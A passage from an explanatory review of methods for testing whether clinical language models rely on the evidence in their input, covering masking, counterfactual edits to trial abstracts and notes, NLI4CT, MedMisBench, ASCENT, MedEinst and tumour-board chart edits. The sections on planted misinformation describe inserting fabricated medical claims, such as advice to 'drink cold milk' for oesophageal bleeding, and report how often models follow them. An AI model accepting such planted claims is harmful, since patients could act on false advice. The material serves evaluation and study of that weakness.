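The study doesn't report scores with and without masking, so we can't tell how much the leak improved performance. The best classifier reached 85.8% with the remaining text and measurements, and the same type of classifier reached 82.2% with measurements alone, which suggests that the text contributed little after cleaning. But the measurements may also have leaked the diagnosis. The printed formula fills in a missing value with the average among patients who have the same diagnosis. The team describes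 this as ordinary mean substitution, so the formula may be a mistake, but if they applied it as written, the filled-in values contained information about the diagnosis.

Masking the stated diagnosis sometimes barely changes a classifier's performance. In *Note2Narr*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn counsellors' notes on 224 Chinese university students into 981 invented counselling dialogues. They trained simple word-frequency classifiers to predict 19 combinations of a diagnosis and its severity or course, then masked disease names, severity terms and phrases such as "diagnosed with". They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a model ranks the rare positive cases first. Masking changed the average AUPRC over the 19 labels by at most 0.005 for each of the four classifiers, and the best classifier scored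 0.405 both before and after.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the predictions didn't depend only on explicit diagnostic wording. That is fair, but the test had little such wording to remove. Only 47 students had dialogues containing diagnostic phrases, and only 14 had dialogues with a correct disease name close to a severity term. The test set had 45 students, and the confidence interval for the best score ran from 0.333 to 0.565. The paper doesn't explicitly state whether the team retrained the classifiers on masked text. If they did, the result shows that the remaining words were sufficient for the predictions, but the original classifiers could still have relied on the diagnostic wording.

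Synthetic text also poses a problem because, while generating the dialogues, the system checked each one against the student's diagnostic label and rewrote passages that didn't match. The label could therefore influence a dialogue's symptoms, events and tone even if the disease was never named, and masking words can't remove that influence. Real counselling sessions would not be shaped by a label assigned in advance.

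In clinical interviews, the interviewer's questions may reveal the diagnosis. DAIC-WOZ is a set of 189 interviews that researchers use to train models to detect depression. A person in another room controls the animated interviewer, Ellie, using a fixed set of 191 prompts. Several teams had reported high scores from models that used Ellie's prompts as well as the participants' answers, and argued that the prompts supplied helpful context. Burdisso and colleagues (2024) suspected that a bias in the prompts had inflated these scores.

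The person controlling Ellie hears an answer before choosing the next prompt, so a follow-up question can reveal something about the participant. Deleting everything the participant said tests whether a model can still detect depression from the questions alone. If it can, it's using the interviewer's behaviour, which may differ in another clinic. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) examines such interviewer effects in depression interviews more generally. The DAIC-WOZ test set has only 47 interviews, so each one accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models mean little.

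### When the note repeats itself

Removing one passage at a time can produce very large effects or none at all. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) removed symptoms instead of diagnoses, using a procedure called leave-one-symptom-out. Ahmed fine-tuned Clef-Flash, a model that scores a fixed list of diseases without generating text, on short descriptions of 24 conditions. The removal test covered only four descriptions, which Ahmed wrote for it, so it is an illustration and not a systematic evaluation.

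Deleting "dry silvery scales peeling off" from a description of psoriasis lowered the model's probability for psoriasis from over 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo with 99.59% confidence. Deleting "painful swelling in my joints" from a description of arthritis lowered the probability for arthritis from 98.69% to 8.18%. But in the asthma and malaria descriptions, no single deletion changed the probability by more than 0.02 points.

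Ahmed attributes this stability to the other symptoms, which still supported the diagnosis. The malaria patient had chills, high fevers, drenching sweats and attacks every two days, so any three of these may be enough. Part of the stability also comes from measuring in probabilities. Removing the chills lowered the probability of malaria only from 99.98% to 99.96%, although this is the halving of the odds described above.

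Deleting a symptom also differs from deleting a diagnosis, because it changes the case. If a rash has no silvery scales, a doctor might reasonably consider impetigo, though not with 99.59% confidence. Deleting the word "psoriasis" from a note doesn't change the patient's illness or symptoms.

Stated diagnoses have the same redundancy problem, because doctors repeat them. An invented discharge note might read, "Admitted with pneumonia. Amoxicillin given for pneumonia. Pneumonia resolving at discharge." Two hypothetical models both give "yes" a probability of 0.95. Model A relies on the diagnosis and needs only one mention of it. Model B ignores the diagnosis and relies on the antibiotic.

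| Text removed | Model A, probability of "yes" | Model B, probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Any one mention of pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Any two mentions | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All three mentions | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Removing one mention of the diagnosis at a time has no effect on either model, so we would wrongly conclude that neither uses the diagnosis. Removing all three mentions has an effect of 0.75 on Model A and still none on Model B.

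Another option is to calculate Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. We remove the mentions in every possible order and average the effect of each. In Model A, a mention matters only when it's the last one left, which happens in a third of the orders, so each mention gets a value of 0.25. This gives sensible results, but the computation grows quickly. Three mentions can be kept or removed in eight combinations, and twenty in more than a million, so SHAP software has to use approximations or exploit the structure of particular models.

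Removing all mentions together takes much less work, but the search has to find every one. If the tester overlooks a single "PNA", Model A will still answer "yes" with a probability of 0.95. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a diagnosis, unless someone has checked that the diagnosis is gone.

### What a drop in performance shows

The edit itself can also change a model's answer. If we delete only the word "pneumonia" from "no evidence of pneumonia. No antibiotics", the remaining text is ungrammatical and unlike most of what the model was trained on. A change in its answer might come from the missing information or from the broken grammar. Ahmed removed whole clauses and kept the grammar intact, which reduces the problem. Retraining on masked notes makes the edits familiar, but we are then no longer testing the original model.

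A placeholder can still reveal the diagnosis it replaces. If we replace "pneumonia" with a placeholder throughout the invented collection of 1,000 notes and retrain, the placeholder appears in exactly the notes where the word did, so a classifier can use it as the word-spotter used the word and still get 91% right. Shetty and colleagues avoided this by excluding the placeholder from the features, which is easy with word counts. A language model receives the whole text, including the placeholder, so it's safer to use one placeholder for every disease or to remove complete sentences.

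Even a large drop after a clean edit shows only that the model depended on the deleted passage. Suppose a note reads "pneumonia confirmed on X-ray". The word-spotter answers "yes", then "no" once we delete the sentence. This is the largest possible effect, yet the same program would have answered "yes" to "pneumonia ruled out on X-ray". Similarly, Clef-Flash may have recognised silvery scales as a sign of psoriasis, or it may have reacted to the word "silvery" wherever it occurs. The second possibility is realistic because a linear classifier using only the frequencies of words and word pairs scored 98.75% on the same benchmark, against 95.4% for Clef-Flash. To find out whether a model understands a passage or only depends on it, a tester has to keep the words about the disease and change what the passage asserts.

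## Reversing a statement that gives the answer

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to a text that alters one chosen fact and leaves the rest as it was. Here that fact is the answer, so a model that uses the statement has to reverse its answer when the statement is reversed.

### Scoring pairs of texts

Each original text and its edited version form a pair with opposite correct answers. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. Accuracy against the reversed label is the share of edited texts for which the model gives the new correct answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right.

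In the invented collection of 1,000 notes, 270 mention pneumonia, of which 190 affirm it and 80 deny it. If a tester reverses the statement in each of these 270 notes, the word-spotter answers "yes" to all 540 texts. Its accuracy is 70% on the originals and 30% on the reversed notes. Its flip rate and pair accuracy are both zero because it can't tell the two versions of a note apart, which the 70% alone wouldn't show.

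A high flip rate doesn't prove much by itself either, because a model that swaps "yes" and "no" changes its answer in every pair but is wrong every time.

Two separate accuracies don't determine pair accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 60 of the 100 reversed texts. It has made 10 errors on the originals and 40 on the reversed texts. If the 10 fall in the same pairs as the 40, they spoil 40 pairs and the pair accuracy is 60%. If they fall in different pairs, they spoil 50 and it is 50%. In general, with accuracy $a$ on the originals and $b$ on the reversed texts, the pair accuracy $P$ lies in the range

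$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

When there are only two possible answers, the flip rate $F$ settles the matter. The answers differ when both are right or both are wrong, and the share of pairs with both wrong is $1 - a - b + P$, so

$$F = 2P + 1 - a - b$$

In the example, a flip rate of 50% means a pair accuracy of 50%, and a flip rate of 70% means 60%.

### Cancer trials with the results reversed

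Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, applied this test to published trials instead of patients' notes. They took 250 two-arm randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Each trial had a single primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a trial succeeded. Of these trials, 146 met their endpoint and 104 did not. The models had to classify each trial with one word, "positive" or "negative".

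Parametric knowledge is especially a problem with published trials, because a model may have seen the paper in training and could recognise the trial and recall its result without using the abstract. The researchers therefore varied how much of the paper they gave the model. At one extreme, they gave it only the DOI, the article's identifier, which doesn't state the result. They also edited each abstract to report the opposite result. Finally, they put the original DOI next to the edited abstract, so that the result a model might recall from the DOI conflicted with the one in the abstract.

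| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only (95% confidence interval) | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The figures are accuracies. In the last two rows, the reversed result counts as correct.

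The models almost always followed the reversed abstracts. Windisch and colleagues define a flip rate but report no figures for it. This hardly matters, because accuracies this high leave only a narrow range for pair accuracy, about 95% to 96% for GPT-5.2 and about 93% to 96% for Claude.

The titles provide a tougher test than the DOIs. The team had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the result, so very few titles state the outcome, but the models still got 79 to 88% of trials right from the title alone. Windisch and colleagues suggest that titles contain weak clues, such as the type of treatment, and that the models may also recognise famous trials. This information was still there in the reversed condition, where 237 titles were unchanged, but the models' answers followed the abstract.

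All three models must get some information from the DOI alone, because each called successful trials positive more often than unsuccessful ones. Claude did so for 63% of the successful trials and 37% of the unsuccessful ones, a gap too large to be luck with this many trials, and the other two models show similar gaps. Accuracy shows this less clearly. Always answering "positive" would score 58.4%, and only GPT-5.2 clearly did better, since the confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude include that figure. However, a program that always answers "positive" can't distinguish any trial from any other, so a model can match its score and still be using the DOI. Windisch and colleagues point out that the models may be using the publisher, journal or year, which a DOI can reveal, rather than a memory of the trial. Swapping DOIs between trials from the same journal and year would help to separate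 these explanations.

The evidence that adding the DOI makes models rely less on the abstract is weak. With the DOI added to the reversed abstracts, accuracy fell by one percentage point for Gemini and Claude, or two to three trials, and did not change for GPT-5.2. Most of the new errors were on trials that had actually failed but that the edited abstract described as successful. Gemini classified 96% of these correctly without the DOI and 92% with it, a difference of about four trials. Windisch and colleagues interpret this as occasional interference from the identifier. However, they ran the models at default settings without a fixed random seed, so rerunning them on the same input might also have changed a few answers.

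GPT-5.2 and Gemini did slightly better on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the editing could plausibly explain it too. Some of the original abstracts didn't clearly report the primary endpoint, so the annotators had to consult the full paper. An editor who reverses a vague result may well state it more clearly. Windisch and colleagues also warn that editing can leave unnatural wording that a model could exploit.

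### Matching cue words

The experiment rules out identifiers and memory as the main basis for the answers. It doesn't show that the models understood the abstracts, because reversing a result also changes the wording. For example, "The trial met its primary endpoint" becomes "the trial did not meet its primary endpoint", and a program that searches for "did not" would pass.

Other edits would reveal a cue matcher, such as a program that answers "negative" if the abstract contains "did not" and "positive" otherwise. An invented abstract might read: "Progression-free survival was the primary endpoint and overall survival the secondary one. The drug improved progression-free survival. The drug improved overall survival."

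| Edit | Right answer | Cue matcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not improve progression-free survival" | changes to negative | changes to negative |
| The same reversal in other words: "Progression-free survival was the same in both arms" | changes to negative | stays positive |
| Only the secondary result reversed: "The drug did not improve overall survival" | stays positive | changes to negative |
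| Then the two endpoints swapped, so that overall survival is the primary one | changes to negative | stays negative |

A better program that looked for "did not" only next to "progression-free survival" would pass the edit to the secondary result but fail the paraphrase and the swap. The swap is the hardest edit because it leaves every sentence about results unchanged. To get it right, a model has to connect the results with a statement elsewhere in the abstract about which endpoint is primary.

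The trial data contain a weak version of the third edit. Windisch and colleagues changed secondary outcomes only when the abstract would otherwise have contradicted itself, so some edited abstracts presumably report a failed primary endpoint beside a successful secondary one. A model that reacted to any cue anywhere in the abstract would have made errors on these, so such crude matching is unlikely, although the study doesn't report how many of these abstracts there were.

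The boundary between matching cues and using semantic content isn't sharp, since ConText also works from a list of phrases. In practice, it matters how far a model's rule extends beyond the phrases in the test.

### Paraphrases and contradictions in NLI4CT

An earlier competition, described in *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), did combine reversals with paraphrases. It used NLI4CT, a dataset of breast cancer trial reports. A system reads part of a report and a statement about it, such as "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days", and decides whether the report supports or contradicts the statement. The organisers rewrote the 500 test statements in several ways to get 5,000 new ones. In this example, changing the duration to "lasts 2 weeks" keeps the meaning, while "lasts a total of 3 hours" reverses the right answer. They also appended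 irrelevant medical definitions to statements, which doesn't change the right answer.

They scored the systems with two new measures. Let $y_i$ be an original statement and $x_i$ its edited version, and let $f$ be 1 if the system answers "supported" and 0 if it answers "contradicted". Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(y_i) - f(x_i)|$$

where the sum covers only edits that reverse the right answer, and only originals that the system got right. This is a flip rate restricted to pairs that start with a correct answer. Multiplied by the accuracy on the same originals, it gives the pair accuracy.

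$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - |f(y_i) - f(x_i)|\big)$$

covers the edits that leave the right answer unchanged. It doesn't require the answers to be correct. A program that answered "supported" every time would have a perfect consistency of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.

| Team and model | F1 on the original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
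| Edinburgh Clinical NLP, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU-NLP, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| YNU-HPCC, DeBERTa | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| iML, SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Concordia University, BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

These systems are more than two years old, so the table is weak evidence about current models. It still shows that an ordinary score such as F1 can miss large differences. The Edinburgh and YNU-HPCC systems differ by one point in F1 and by 28 points in faithfulness. The BART system changed its answer for 3% of the edits that reversed the meaning and for 61% of those that preserved it. Ignoring the edits would not explain this result, because a system that did so would have had high consistency.

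Across the 25 systems, average faithfulness was 0.72 and average consistency was 0.67. The high faithfulness scores may be somewhat inflated. When the organisers reworded a statement to contradict the original, they always labelled the result "contradicted". A system that gave that answer whenever a statement looked unfamiliar would therefore score well on faithfulness, and only a low consistency score on paraphrases would reveal the problem. Some teams also trained their systems on their own edits, which were similar to those in the test. Jullien and colleagues warn that such systems may not cope with new kinds of edits.

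### Negation and uncertainty in patients' notes

A doctor's note is harder to reverse than a trial abstract. If we change only the diagnosis in the cough patient's note, it reads, "Chest X-ray clear, evidence of pneumonia. No antibiotics. Home today." The note now contradicts itself. A model that still answers "no" may have ignored the edit, or it may have given more weight to the clear X-ray and the lack of antibiotics. Windisch and colleagues avoided this problem by editing both the Results and the Conclusions of all 250 abstracts. In a note, the tester would also have to change the X-ray finding and perhaps the treatment, and enough of these changes would turn it into a note about a different patient.

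One way around the problem is to use short notes in which a single sentence contains all the relevant evidence. The tester can then vary its assertion status: "pneumonia", "no pneumonia", "possible pneumonia", "pneumonia in 2019", "mother had pneumonia". For each version, the tester asks whether the patient has pneumonia now, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell from the note". The model should get credit only if all five answers are right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each version could get anywhere from 50 to 90% of the complete sets right.

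Statements of uncertainty also need the third answer option. If the model can only answer "yes" or "no", there is no agreed right answer for "possible pneumonia", so the tester cannot count either a flip or an unchanged answer as an error. The tester can still compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes". If the model takes the word "possible" into account, that probability should be lower than for a confirmed pneumonia and higher than for an excluded one.

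Broad benchmarks of clinical text can't replace such tests. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, and the best overall score was 55.5 out of 100. That score is an average across tasks that include finding disease names, assigning billing codes and writing summaries, so a low score could come from missed negations, unfamiliar codes or a language the model handles badly.

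### Following a false statement

In the trial experiment, a model was right to follow the edited text, but other researchers plant a false statement and count following it as an error. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gives the example of a note altered to tell a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this as ordinary advice. The team also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by physicians.

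According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted the false information in roughly 32% of cases overall, almost 47% for hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while others accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims. Reuters and HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* both report that the study covered 20 models, but the press release mentions nine.

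Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The contrast between hospital notes and Reddit doesn't establish this, because the claims differ as well as the style. A myth common enough to collect from Reddit has probably been corrected many times, and the models may have seen those corrections in training. There are no such corrections for a recommendation invented for the study. A cleaner test would put the same false claim into both kinds of text.

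*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. It has 10,932 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical examinations. A language model wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong option, for instance by inventing a threshold or an exception to a rule. The researchers ask each question once alone and once with one of these sentences added. They count an attack as successful if the tested model answers correctly without the sentence but incorrectly with it.

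Adding false sentences lowered mean accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of attacks succeeded. In most successful attacks, the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning was the most accurate model without the false sentences, but it was among the easier ones to mislead, and its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 29.9%. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning started at 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its correct answers.

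In another version of the test, the model receives a sentence for every option, including a true one for the right option. Mean accuracy is then 70.5%, almost the same as with no additions. But 18.7% of the originally correct answers became wrong, which is roughly 13% of all questions. About as many must have gone from wrong to right, presumably with help from the true sentence, so about a quarter of the outcomes changed even though accuracy barely did.

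Zhou and colleagues also varied who seems to make the false claim. Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of cases when the claim appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note, in 65.2% when the text simply stated it, and in 18.5% when it was presented as the patient's belief. Compared with simply stating the claim, attributing it to an authority raised the success rate by only about 4 points, while attributing it to the patient lowered it by about 47, although the paper describes formal, authoritative wording as the most damaging. A careful reader would also distinguish a patient's belief from an assertion, since "The patient believes that antibiotics cure colds" can be true even though the belief is false.

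Longer reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. It lowered the success rate of attacks slightly for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A warning that the added context might be false reduced the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that received it. Web search cut the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of very difficult questions.

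A panel of clinicians, medical students and researchers reviewed 89 items and judged the original answer still correct after the insertion in 84.3% of their ratings, so some of the changed answers counted as errors may have been justified. The panel also rated 38.2% of the model responses it reviewed as wrong, influenced by the false claim and potentially seriously harmful. The reviewed responses were wrong more often than those in the benchmark as a whole (84% against 62%), so the 38.2% figure doesn't estimate how often misled models give dangerous answers.

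### A wrong diagnosis earlier in the record

False statements in real records are often sincere, as when a doctor writes down a first impression that stays in the chart after later findings contradict it. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits examination cases into steps such as symptoms, physical examination and laboratory results. At each step, the model receives the findings so far and the clinicians' earlier impressions, and names the disorders to suspect at that point. In 75 cases, the researchers replaced the latest impression with one that was too broad, too specific or irrelevant, or moved it to a different step.

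OpenAI's o3-mini lost at most 0.05 in F1. Choi and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of cases. It scored 0.63 with an irrelevant impression but only 0.15 with one that was too broad. They suggest that this model relies on the content of earlier impressions, and that it discards an obviously wrong one but gets too little information from a vague one.

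That explanation is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the findings are still in the text. If the model can answer correctly when given an unrelated diagnosis, it should also be able to when given "respiratory disorder". The fine-tuned model may instead have learned to match the previous impression's level of detail, so a vague impression would lead to a vague answer, which the scoring counts as wrong. Checking how many of its answers became too broad would distinguish the two explanations.

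In a further test, the models received their own earlier impressions instead of the clinicians'. The F1 score of o3-mini fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and none of its 275 wrong impressions was followed by a recovery at a later step. Choi and colleagues attribute this to errors carrying over from step to step. But the score had already dropped from 0.66 to 0.14 at the first diagnostic step, where the dataset by design has no earlier impression to carry over. Something else about this test must have lowered the scores, so the test can't be used to measure how strongly a wrong diagnosis in the record misleads a model.

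### When a model should defer to the text

A model that ignored every inserted sentence would keep all its correct answers on MedMisBench but miss the reversed trial results. A model that followed every one would do the opposite. Whether a model should follow the text depends first on the question, so neither a high nor a low rate of following it is good in itself. If someone asks what the discharge note recommends, the correct answer is cold milk, but a patient who asks whether to drink it should be told no.

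A note is usually the best evidence a model has about a particular patient, just as an abstract is about a particular trial. General knowledge can make a statement such as "no evidence of pneumonia" more or less likely, but it can't settle whether this patient has the disease. For claims about medicine in general, though, there is plenty of evidence outside the note. Most of the false sentences in MedMisBench are general claims, which may be why web search helped so much.

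Even for general claims, a model shouldn't automatically favor what it learned in training over the text. A threshold that contradicts its training may come from a guideline updated afterward. Without a search tool, the model can't reliably distinguish a new rule from an invented one. Some compliance with fake guidelines is therefore more reasonable than it appears from the success rates, though it would be better to check an unfamiliar rule.

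But some of the failures occur even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *MedMisBench* counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without the false sentence. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of illogical requests about drugs, likewise found that models often comply even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

Contradictions within a record are the hardest case. If an early note says "pneumonia" and a later one says "X-ray clear, pneumonia ruled out", the later statement is normally correct, but a copied-forward diagnosis or a typing error can make it wrong. A careful clinician would point out the conflict and look for its cause. Most of these experiments don't allow a model to do so. Windisch and colleagues accepted only "positive" or "negative", so a model that had memorized the real trial and detected the discrepancy could not report it. Allowing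 another answer, such as "the sources conflict", would distinguish models that detect a contradiction from those that only choose one source.

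## Changing the finding on which a diagnosis or treatment depends

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gives a change to a patient's weight in an examination question as an example of a valid counterfactual edit. The question asks for the loading dose of heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing, for a 50 kg man with a suspected clot in his lungs. Heparin spreads through 60 mL per kilogram of body weight and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so he needs 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If he weighed 100 kg, he would need 3,000.

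The case never states the dose, so the model has to infer the new answer from the changed evidence. In the reversed trial abstracts, the edit supplied the new answer and the model only had to report it. A wrong answer here can mean that the model overlooked the changed fact, didn't know what it implies, or misjudged its weight against the rest of the case. Only overlooking it clearly points to a shortcut. The tester may also be wrong about the right answer, because few edits are as clear-cut as the heparin one. Most clinical findings make a diagnosis more or less likely without settling it.

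### Trap cases in MedEinst

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change a diagnosis when the decisive finding changes. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one. The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case, which is the same case with one finding replaced so that a different disease is the right answer.

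The cases come from DDXPlus, a large dataset of simulated patients with a probability for each possible diagnosis. Chen and colleagues kept only patients whose true diagnosis and closest alternative differed in probability by less than 0.5%, so a single finding could plausibly change which was more likely. A language model rewrote each record as a first-person account. It then found a phrase typical of the true disease but not of the alternative, chose a comparable finding from the DDXPlus description of the alternative, and rewrote only the sentence containing that phrase.

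In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case he says, "I have had a spontaneous pneumothorax", and the right answer is that he has another one. In the trap case, the only change is that he reports a past deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg, instead of a pneumothorax. The right answer is then pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The model in the example answered "pneumothorax" both times.

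Whether that was a mistake depends on how strongly each history counts. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{p(\text{finding} \mid \text{pneumothorax})}{p(\text{finding} \mid \text{embolism})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pneumothorax is four times as likely as an embolism before considering the man's history. If a past pneumothorax multiplies the odds by 5, they become 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of pneumothorax. If a past clot divides the original odds by 10, they become 4 to 10, and embolism is the better answer. But if it divides them by only 3, they become 4 to 3, or 57%, and a perfect reasoner would still give the trap answer, "pneumothorax". In practice a doctor would order a scan. Chen and colleagues also built a diagnostic agent, which in its published reasoning wrongly treats the old clot as ruling out a pneumothorax.

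The researchers had three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge each trap case, and at least two had to accept its new diagnosis. Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 pairs, answering seven yes/no questions on points such as plausibility and whether the edit was minimal. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of these pairs passed, but that the pass rate on one of the questions was 94.3%. If a pair had to pass all seven questions, the overall rate could not be higher than the rate on any one of them, so the two figures must count different things.

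A bigger problem is that the judges' prompt included the intended diagnosis, and they had to decide whether the evidence made it "a plausible and likely diagnosis". That is an easier standard to meet than being more likely than the original diagnosis. Both an embolism and a pneumothorax are plausible in the 22-year-old, for example. The paper reports no test in which physicians diagnosed the trap cases without knowing the intended answer.

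The main measure is the bias trap rate, a conditional probability:

$$R_{\text{bias}} = P\big(\text{control diagnosis on the trap case} \mid \text{control case correct}\big)$$

The condition excludes cases that a model couldn't diagnose in the first place. GPT-5 got 54 of every 100 control cases right. On the 54 matching trap cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 28 times, gave the right new one 16 times and named some other disease 10 times. Its bias trap rate is 28 out of 54, or 52%.

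| Model | Control cases correct | Old diagnosis on the trap (bias trap rate) | Right new diagnosis | Another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |
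| The team's agent, using Qwen3-32B | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

The last three columns are shares of the pairs in which the model got the control case right, and the last two are derived from other numbers in the paper.

Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models have stronger expectations and are therefore more prone to the effect. GPT-5 has a higher bias trap rate than Claude, but the two models found the right new diagnosis equally often. Claude's trap rate is lower because its wrong answers more often named a third disease. Lingshu-7B has one of the lowest trap rates for the same reason. Gemini and Baichuan fit the team's conclusion better, because they also found the new diagnosis less often.

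A trap rate near 50% is not alarming in itself, because a program that narrowed each case down to the two intended diseases and picked one at random would score the same. But that program would also be right on half the trap cases, whereas all the models except the agent repeated the old diagnosis clearly more often than they found the new one. This could come from a habit of matching common patterns or from the unchanged evidence, which in the example still includes the family history. Counting only pairs with a correct control also selects those in which the model already favoured the old disease.

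A GPT-5 auditor classified GPT-5's errors, and human experts checked a subset of its classifications. In over 35% of the errors, the changed finding didn't appear in the model's written reasoning. These errors are the most likely to come from a shortcut, although written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reached its answer. The auditor classified the rest as cases where GPT-5 mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight or explained it away.

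### Edited cancer charts and the Causal Sensitivity Score

At a tumour board, specialists meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) edited the charts of 224 tumour-board cases and checked whether six models changed their treatment recommendations in response. The charts are as long as real-world ones, with a median of about 80,000 characters.

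Before running any model, Turk wrote a catalogue of 12 edits that specified which charts each edit applies to, how the text changes, how the recommendations should change, and how to score the result. One edit replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative" in breast and stomach cancer. Drugs such as trastuzumab target the HER2 protein, so the model should stop recommending them after the edit. It scores 1 if it drops all of these drugs, 0.5 if it drops some or only expresses doubt in its rationale, and 0 if it still recommends them. Another language model judges the result by comparing the recommendations before and after the edit. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average score over all edits.

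| What the edit changes | Edits scored | Range of scores across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses a biomarker result, such as HER2 | 129 | 0.33–0.52 |
| Adds an earlier treatment that failed | 269 | 0.58–0.87 |
| Deletes mentions of a biomarker | 80 | 0.23–0.41 |
| Adds or removes surgery | 306 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Changes the stage of the disease | 5 | 0.30–1.00 |

Turk compares this score with a rubric score, which mostly measures how many of the expert oncologists' treatment recommendations a model also makes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied on the rubric, but Claude responded more to the edits.

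| Model | Rubric score | Sensitivity | Sensitivity, Claude Opus 4.7 judging every model | Sensitivity without the surgery edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

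Turk writes that the two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. The rank correlation is −0.49, but with only six models that is compatible with no relation (p = 0.36). The surgery edits make up 39% of the total. Leaving them out, as in the last column (calculated from the scores for each kind of edit), moves GPT-5 from fourth place to second, leaves GPT-5.4 last, and brings the correlation close to zero. So a good rubric score doesn't guarantee sensitivity, but there's little evidence that the two conflict.

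That result depends partly on the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4 so that GPT-5.4 wouldn't grade its own answers. Opus was the stricter judge. When it judged every model, the ranking stayed the same, but the other five scores fell by 4 to 7 points, and GPT-5.4's gap to the next-worst model, Claude Sonnet, shrank from more than 8 points to less than 3. Most of the original gap therefore came from using different judges. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the remaining gap might be due to chance.

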